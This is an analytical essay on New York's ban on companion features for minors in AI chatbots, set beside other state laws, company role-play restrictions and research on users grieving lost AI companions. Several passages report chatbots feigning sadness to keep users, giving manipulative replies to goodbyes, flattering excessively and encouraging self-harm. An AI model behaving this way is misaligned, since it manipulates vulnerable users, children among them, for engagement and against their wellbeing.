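New York's law doesn't specify when a narrator becomes a character. A chatbot narrating a fantasy game can probably write, "The innkeeper bars the door. 'I'm frightened,' she whispers," because it describes a frightened woman without claiming to be her. The legality is less clear if the player questions the innkeeper and the chatbot answers in her voice for the next 20 messages. Many earlier state laws exempt limited video game features, but New York's doesn't. Narrated stories still look like the safest way for a company to offer minors role play, so Character.AI's Stories should be easier to defend than open-ended chat.

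**A companion says, "I missed you."** This is the clearest violation of the five. It claims a human emotion, implies a personal relationship and could also be an emotional appeal. An on-screen notice that the user is talking to an AI would not make it legal. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. But a company can't simply block the words, because a goblin archer in the fantasy game might say "I missed you" to mean that its arrow missed.

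The law forbids a study bot from telling a pupil, "You were nervous about chemistry last week. How do you feel about today's exam?" The message uses information about her wellbeing from an earlier session and asks about her feelings without being prompted, and both are banned. If she writes that she is nervous again, the bot may respond to that. The law doesn't define a session, so closing the app for ten minutes might start a new one, and the bot could then no longer bring up worries she mentioned that morning. It is also unclear whether her repeated mistakes in chemistry count as "matters personal to the user". If they do, a tutoring bot can't use them to plan the next lesson.

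A chatbot that begins an answer with "Great question" may be flattering the user. The January draft covered flattery only when a chatbot put it above the user's safety, but the final version removes that condition. Flattery usually means excessive or insincere praise, so a court might excuse the phrase once but object if the chatbot used it for every question. Brinsa takes a harder example from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit: "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A child who has just disclosed abuse may need to hear this, but the chatbot is praising the child and claiming to feel an emotion. The company could have it say "It was right to tell someone" instead, which still supports the child and is easier to defend.

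The memory rule may prevent useful replies even when the chatbot is not imitating a friend. In another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the allergy information to warn the child. The company could still have that information on file, since the law, as Brinsa notes, restricts its use. The chatbot could warn every user that the bar contains peanuts, but a general warning is easier to overlook. An exception for safety would have allowed the personal warning without letting a companion use a child's secrets to seem closer.

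### How earlier American laws differ

Most earlier American laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond when someone is in danger. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder at the start of a session and at least every three hours of continuous use. Companies must also detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The new ban on companion features for minors leaves these duties in place.

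California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure and measures to reduce risk, and it lets injured people sue. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it was the first such law with protections specifically for minors. These apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, but unlike New York's new law, SB 243 doesn't make the company check whether every user is a minor.

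*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September, including SB 243 and New York's 2025 law. All 12 require disclosure and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" to block sexual content and prevent emotional manipulation.

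Some of these laws already went beyond reminders. Washington's requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human. Colorado's requires companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Connecticut's is the closest to New York's new law because it forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. New York's law differs mainly in that it is more detailed, covers ordinary conversational habits such as giving opinions and compliments, and limits anyone whose age is unchecked to a restricted version.

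California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 1119, which generally requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour. They must also assess the risks to children every year, publish the assessments and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). If a chatbot tells one child that it missed him, the company can still do well in a California audit, but it can face a penalty in New York even if it took every reasonable precaution.

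California's approach suits these systems better in one respect, because no developer can guarantee every sentence a language model writes. Auditors might also produce the figures on harm to ordinary users that only the companies can now obtain. But an audit's value depends on its standards, and a company could measure explicit content carefully while ignoring emotional dependence. New York's list makes dependence hard to leave out. The two approaches could be combined by using New York's list as the audit standard and penalizing companies that repeatedly fail to meet it.

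More states will probably choose between these models in 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year. Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would ban companion chatbots for minors, but it does not appear to have become law. It would go further than New York's law, which still lets minors use chatbots that behave like tools.

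### Whether reminders help

A reminder that the chatbot is an AI can correct a mistaken belief, but most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to an AI. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, users felt guilt and grief over characters they knew to be artificial, so a reminder would have given them no new information. It might even hurt lonely users to be reminded every three hours that their companion isn't real.

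Reminders could still help. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a chatbot slightly increased people's belief that AI is conscious, so some users may have false beliefs that need correcting. Young children may have more of them, though the trial included only adults. A reminder also interrupts a long session, which could help someone stop for the night regardless of its wording. No trial described so far has measured these possible benefits. Since reminders are easy to add, the main danger is that a legislature will require them and consider the problem solved.

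New York's law is instead meant to remove the behaviour that makes users feel somebody is there. The same trial gives some support to the rule against claiming emotions, although it did not test such claims separately from general friendliness. The evidence for the memory rule is much weaker, and the peanut example shows that the rule has a drawback. None of the trials tested flattery or opinions separately.

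The law also still allows emotional conversation, although in that trial it increased reliance more than a warm manner did. A 15-year-old in New York may tell a chatbot about her troubles every evening, and it may answer, but it can't bring the subject up, remember it the next week or claim to care. These limits should make the chatbot less like a friend, but they may not stop her from depending on it.

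### Objections to the law

Most of the opposition concerns how many products and replies the law covers. The Business Council, criticizing an earlier draft, argued that it would affect reading aids, language apps and shopping assistants that have nothing to do with companionship. One of its examples was a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." Legislators later dropped that draft's rule against a chatbot calling itself "I", but the tutor's sentence could still count as an opinion and as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

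Supporters reply that a law limited to companion apps would miss most children. Common Sense Media argues in its fact sheet on the bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, that even more young people use general chatbots, which can cause the same harm. A child who starts with homework and moves on to personal matters is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. This is a good reason for the law to cover ChatGPT, especially after Adam Raine's death, but a much weaker reason for it to cover every compliment. Legislators could have kept the wide range of products and narrowed the clauses, as the January draft did for flattery.

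Some critics object that a law meant for children intrudes on adults' privacy by making them prove their age too. The Business Council warns that companies would have to collect sensitive data about all their users. Supporters point to the ban on using the data for anything else, the duty to delete it, and the choice of methods for checking age. These are real protections, but users have to trust companies to follow the rules, and a company that breaks them may leak the data before anyone finds out.

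Adults can avoid the age check by accepting the restricted version, which will be good enough for someone who wants a recipe. But suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that he has diabetes and asks for dinner ideas on Tuesday. Unless he has proved his age, the chatbot is not allowed to use what he told it. He has to repeat himself every day or go through the check, even though the law is meant to protect minors.

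Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. Courts are wary of vague limits on speech because people who can't tell what is forbidden tend to avoid saying things that are legal. It is also unusual for an American state to forbid a person or a chatbot from expressing opinions.

Supporters present the law as product safety regulation. The twelve items appear in the text as "design features", and Hochul said that no company should be "peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pretend to be their friends. But nine of the twelve clauses define the feature by what the chatbot generates, usually words. Judge Conway faced a similar problem in Garcia's suit, where she had to separate the app's design from the ideas in the chats.

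A court would probably find some clauses easier to uphold than others. The state has an obvious interest in stopping a product from encouraging children to hurt themselves or hide things from their parents. It would have more trouble justifying a ban on a chatbot telling a 17-year-old which of two novels it prefers. If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against the law or amendment to it appears to have been reported. A company may be waiting to sue until the law takes effect or the attorney general issues regulations, which could narrow the vaguest terms.

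The last objection is that minors will lose educational tools. Tech:NYC says companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council adds that pupils from poorer families would lose most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP New York State Conference, a civil rights organisation, agreed that chatbots can be "powerful learning supports" when no teacher or parent is available. But he supported the bill, arguing that the same tools could create dependence or harm without clear limits, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

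The law allows a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, mark an essay or set a quiz. After the January draft, legislators also added the exemption for research and technical assistance, which might cover a tutor that can discuss only algebra. Pupils directly lose encouragement from the chatbot, historical characters and perhaps a tutor that remembers their weak points.

Minors could lose more if companies decide that serving them is too risky. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to all minors when narrower safeguards failed, and large Chinese companies removed characters that were still legal for adults. A general assistant is worth far more to its maker than those characters were, so OpenAI or Google would probably build a blander version for New York rather than shut teenagers out. A small education company may not be able to afford that, or the legal advice needed to find out whether its chatbot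 may say "great question".

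## How the restrictions compare and what losing a companion does to users

The main restrictions on role play since 2023 differ in whom they cover, what they take away and how much warning they give.

| Restriction | Who it covers | What it removes | Notice | What replaced it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | All users | Erotic role play | None | Nothing at first; after seven weeks, the old version for earlier users | Fewer reviews complaining of harassment; more negative and distressed posts |
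| Character.AI, November 2025 | Under-18s | Open-ended chat | Nearly four weeks | Stories | No public figures on wellbeing or on how many left |
| OpenAI, from December 2025 | Teenagers | Romantic, sexual and violent role play | No known warning period | Other kinds of role play remain | No independent test of long chats |
| Meta, January 2026 | Teenagers | All AI characters | Public announcement | The ordinary assistant remains | Nothing published |
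| Yuanbao, Qwen and Doubao, summer 2026 | All users | User-made characters | Six days for human-like characters on Qwen, 12 on Doubao | Doubao sent users to Maoxiang | Accounts of grief; no count of people affected |
| New York, from January 2027 | Minors, and adults who have not proved their age | Twelve companion features | About nine weeks, for companies | A more tool-like chatbot | Not yet in force |

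OpenAI prohibits certain content and, since August 2026, some of the language that builds a relationship. New York's law restricts the relationship more, because minors can still use the chatbot but it can't claim to have feelings or keep most of its memory of them. Character.AI and Meta blocked access for an age group. The Chinese apps deleted the characters, which ended adults' relationships as well as children's. Luka's ban at Replika targeted content, but it also changed the relationship for users such as Butterworth.

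Four of the six restrictions are mainly meant to protect minors. The other two also affected adults and went well beyond what regulators had required. None of the companies appears to have published measurements of its users' wellbeing before and after the restrictions, so most of the evidence on companion loss comes from online posts.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

The broadest comparison of such losses is by Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*. They started with 79 apps that people could use for companionship, each with at least a million downloads, and searched the news for changes that had disrupted existing relationships. They also searched for services that had already closed. In total, they found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, so the Chinese closures came too late to be included.

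In 11 events, users lost a whole service, a character or a model. Seven events reduced how much people could chat or how much history they could keep, and five narrowed what they could talk about. Four changed the underlying model, two removed an app from one kind of device, and one removed erotic role play from Replika. Companies acted for reasons of safety or legal compliance in 15 events and for commercial or organisational reasons in 11, so users would still lose companions without government restrictions. For example, the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed.

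Do and colleagues rated each event as high or low on four risk factors:

- **Relational discontinuity:** the change removes or severely limits something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation (high in 22 events).
- **Population vulnerability:** the change directly affects children, people with mental health conditions or similar groups (nine events).
- **Communication deficit:** the company does not adequately explain beforehand what will change and when (20 events).
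- **Transition-support deficit:** the company offers no practical help, such as exported chats, temporary access to the old version, a refund or a farewell (22 events).

They based the ratings on facts available before a change takes effect, so a company could use the same list to plan a change. For instance, they rated an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering as low in relational discontinuity because users still had the same model, and rated the model's later removal as high.

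### How distress changed afterwards

Do and colleagues measured reactions using an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a change with a projection of the earlier trend. They could do this for 19 of the events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used programs to label posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, then calculated the daily share of each. They also used a separate word list to score how emotionally intense and how positive the grief-related language was.

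In simplified form, the model for each measure is

expected level on day t = a + bt + c(t) + D(θ + ψt).

Day 0 is the day of the change, a is the usual level and b is the trend before the change. D is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards. θ is the jump on day 0, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. c(t) adjusts for whatever else was happening, using posts from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant. If frightening news made everybody more anxious that week, anxiety should also have risen in those communities. The model estimates all the events together, so a small community with erratic figures has less influence on the result.

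| What posts expressed | Immediate change in odds, average event | Extra change with high relational discontinuity | Extra change without transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | No clear difference |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | No clear difference |
| Depression | No clear change | +9.7% | +7.7% |
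| Loneliness | No clear change | +35.2% | +49.2% |

These are changes in odds, and the absolute changes may be small. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an average event, about 1.11% would have afterwards, or roughly one more post in every 900. The emotional intensity of grief-related language also rose by 0.23 standard deviations.

Some of these estimates are uncertain. Do and colleagues kept a set of results in which they expected no more than 5% to have the wrong sign, a looser test than requiring each interval to exclude zero. The intervals include zero for the average rises in suicidal expression and grief intensity, and for the extra stress and depression. The extra suicidal expression and loneliness are more certain.

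Grief-related language became more intense after relationally discontinuous events, but it also became more positive, which is hard to explain. Perhaps people who lost a companion wrote about how much they had loved it, and their affectionate words scored as positive on the word list.

It is less clear how long the distress lasted. After the initial jump, stress declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the jump would disappear after about 15 days, just after the observations end. Anxiety, suicidal expression and grief intensity did not clearly decline on average within the two weeks observed. The extra loneliness after events without transition support faded faster and, at the estimated rate, would be gone in ten or eleven days.

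Poor communication made no clear difference on the day of the change, but depression then rose by 1.4% a day more than after well-announced events, though this estimate is also uncertain. There was no clear extra effect on vulnerable groups, but this is weak evidence that they weren't affected more, because few events affected them directly and the people posting may not have belonged to those groups.

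This study classified posts by Reddit users rather than patients, and its classifications are not diagnoses. Like the earlier study of Replika posts, it did not follow the same people over time, so a change in who was posting could also have raised the figures. The classifier for suicidal expression was trained on word patterns from a forum about suicide. Since users often describe a lost companion as dead, it may have mislabeled some of their mourning as suicidal.

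Unless a change cut off access entirely, Do and colleagues included it only if users had visibly objected. The averages therefore describe closures and controversial changes, and probably overstate the effect of a typical restriction.

### A companion that closed and a model that users wanted back

The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it closed in September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed 58 of them in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Many planned for the closure with their companions, and most saved the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

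According to Syracuse University, a few of them were merely disappointed, while others were distraught and turned to one another in online forums. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes Mike, who had made a companion named Anne, as saying "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." He and the others knew that their companions were not real people. Banks recruited volunteers through a forum for Soulmate users, so people who deleted the app without being upset are probably underrepresented.

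OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general model, but some users had built companions on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and asked the model to write its own eulogy. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

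*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights. Language about grief and friendship did not follow this pattern.

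So part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and a company could reduce that part without keeping the model forever. But the posts came from only 381 accounts and all carried the protest's hashtag, so they cannot show how many ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o. Wu later gathered 61,846 posts over eight months. This is a much fuller record of the protest, but it still covers only people who joined it.

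Unlike Banks, Lai found few accounts of users moving their companions to another service. One user explained that without GPT-4o, the companion was "not Rui". A Soulmate user who thought of a companion as a description and some memories could try to recreate it on another service, but someone who identified it with one company's model had nowhere to move it. A file of old chats may therefore help the first user by providing enough to recreate the companion, but only remind the second that theirs is gone.

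### What research on grief can and cannot establish

In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies on companion loss, selected from 977 records. Half of the studies were purely qualitative. Users reported crying, confusion, sleeplessness and feeling as if they were talking to a stranger. Some tried to restore the companion with new instructions or by getting round its filters. Others moved to another app, and some deleted the app, set time limits or put more effort into human relationships.

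The review draws no conclusions about cause. The reports of depression and withdrawal come mostly from interviews and online posts, and none is based on a clinical diagnosis. At least three of the 14 studies concern ordinary use or an imagined loss. The review also excluded papers behind paywalls. Replika is the most common subject, so some of the apparent agreement comes from studying the same app repeatedly.

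The review helps explain why this grief can be lonely. Psychologists call grief "disenfranchised" when other people do not recognise the loss. A man who has lost a chatbot may expect to be laughed at rather than offered the condolences a widow gets. An online forum could then become his main source of comfort, which would make such forums a poor guide to how other users are coping.

### How a company could end a companion less harmfully

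Warning users in advance is the measure with the best experimental support. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared sudden and forewarned endings to an immersive interaction with an AI. The warning reduced feelings of loss by 1.55 standard deviations among strongly attached people and by 0.81 among the others. It had no negative commercial effect. However, an encounter in an experiment creates a much weaker bond than two years of daily conversation.

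Do and colleagues found no immediate benefit from good communication. This may be because notice moves some of the distress to the day of the announcement, while they tested for a break only at the change itself. A warning also gives people time to do practical things such as saving their chats, though Qwen's six days left very little time for that. But a company that discovers a character encouraging suicide should not leave it running for another month so that users can prepare.

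Companies could also end access gradually. Character.AI did this for minors by shrinking their daily limit, though nobody seems to have measured whether it helped. A gradual end gives users time to find something else to do, but it could also keep them hoping that the company will change its mind.

False hope appears to be a problem. For *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chat, watched the character fail again and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

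This seems to conflict with the Replika experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which an option to restore the old companion reduced mourning, but that option would actually have brought the companion back. A company that can offer the old version should do so clearly, and one that can't should give a firm end date.

Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than those whose companion a company had changed, perhaps only because they were readier to leave. Their methods are still worth copying. One user made rules against returning to the chat, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement, and stressed the importance of not facing the breakup alone. Another realized through a companion that they were transgender, then chose to leave the chatbot to live more fully offline.

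A planned goodbye could give other users some of that control. One GPT-4o user in Lai's collection wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketched a cloud-shaped companion that exists only for a limited time. At the end, it reviews what the user has practised and says that those skills "leave with you, not with me". The researchers have not shown that these design proposals reduce grief.

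The company would have to control such a farewell carefully, because De Freitas and colleagues found companion chatbots giving manipulative replies to goodbyes. Daniel, the devoted partner described earlier, could thank the user and mention the friend she had begun to confide in, but he should not plead with her to find him on another app.

Users may want to export their chats as a keepsake or to rebuild the character elsewhere. Letting them have a keepsake is easy to defend even if the company believes the relationship was unhealthy, but rebuilding the character may defeat the purpose of the removal. Do and colleagues' results support transition help in general, but the study groups exports, refunds, continued access and mental health resources into a single category, so it can't show which of these reduced loneliness.

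Some users will also need a person to talk to. Replika's Reddit moderators posted suicide hotlines, but a company could arrange support before announcing the change and tell users where to find it. For minors, it could tell parents the date in advance and explain that their child may grieve. Setzer's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI, so a clinician may not think to ask about a chatbot when a teenager's mood suddenly gets worse.

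### Harm from removal or a sign of dependence

The distress can count as an argument against removing companions, since the company takes a source of comfort from people who may have few others and leaves them lonelier. It can also count as an argument that the removal was overdue, if people in such distress had become too reliant on a commercial product and letting them continue would have made a later loss worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

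Users' grief alone doesn't show which of these views is right. People grieve when they lose friends who were good for them, but they also suffer at first when they give up an addiction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a married man who role-played as a prince with a female knight and found that the story was crowding out his family. He chose to delete the app and felt "broken". His pain doesn't show that he was wrong to leave, so similar pain after a company restricts role play doesn't show that the company was wrong.

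Individual accounts from China support both views. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, a woman named Chen describes a Doubao character modelled on her former boyfriend. After more than 35,000 messages, she felt that it had made her cling to the past. This looks like dependence, but losing the character did not free her from it. She paid to make another version elsewhere and would gladly pay Doubao to bring back the original. A postgraduate named Li had talked to her character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another user, Tang, mainly used her characters to develop stories, so losing them is unlikely to have cured an emotional dependence.

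Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to tell the two explanations apart. They would need to measure dependence beforehand, separately from affection for the character, by asking about lost sleep, neglected work and failed attempts to stop. A bad first fortnight, which is all that Do and colleagues observed, fits both explanations. If dependence was the main problem, the most dependent users should later sleep better and see more people than similar users who kept their companions. If the companion was mainly a support, users with few friends should still be lonelier six months later.

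A company that has already decided to close a feature could provide the comparison group by choosing at random which adult accounts lose access in January and which in April, with the same notice and support for everyone. Outside researchers would compare the two groups in March. Delaying the closure for some users would be unethical if the company thought the feature immediately dangerous, but companies often introduce changes in stages anyway.

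### Moving to other apps

Any benefit of a removal also depends on where users go next. Most of Banks's participants tried to preserve their companion for use elsewhere, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote one user who had moved a companion from ChatGPT to the app Kindroid. In China, smaller companion apps reported an influx of users after the closures, and at least one app that stayed open had much weaker safeguards. This evidence doesn't show what share of users move, how long they stay or how many choose an app with weaker safeguards.

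Some users fail to find a replacement. Tang tried Maoxiang but disliked the advertisements and how often the characters broke role, and mostly gave up. Li searched several platforms for her old character and was disappointed every time, according to Sixth Tone. An app may therefore gain many new accounts from people who leave within a week.

The missing figure matters because removal may not reduce harm if many users move to a riskier app. As a rough calculation, suppose a share m of affected users move to an app where harm is r times as common, and the rest stop using companions. Removal then reduces the total harm from chats only if m × r is less than 1. In the tests with simulated users described earlier, harmful replies were about 2.3 times as common on Character.AI as on Replika. At that ratio, the benefit would disappear if about 43% of users moved from the safer app to the riskier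 one. The calculation leaves out the distress of losing the companion and any good it did. It also treats all users alike, although the most attached probably have the strongest reason to look for a replacement.

A restriction on one app leaves users more alternatives than a law covering the whole market. But even a broad law is harder to enforce against a small foreign website or a model that someone runs on their own computer. Download figures would capture only part of users' movement to these alternatives. Researchers could learn more by recruiting a sample of users before a closure, then contacting them one month and six months after it.
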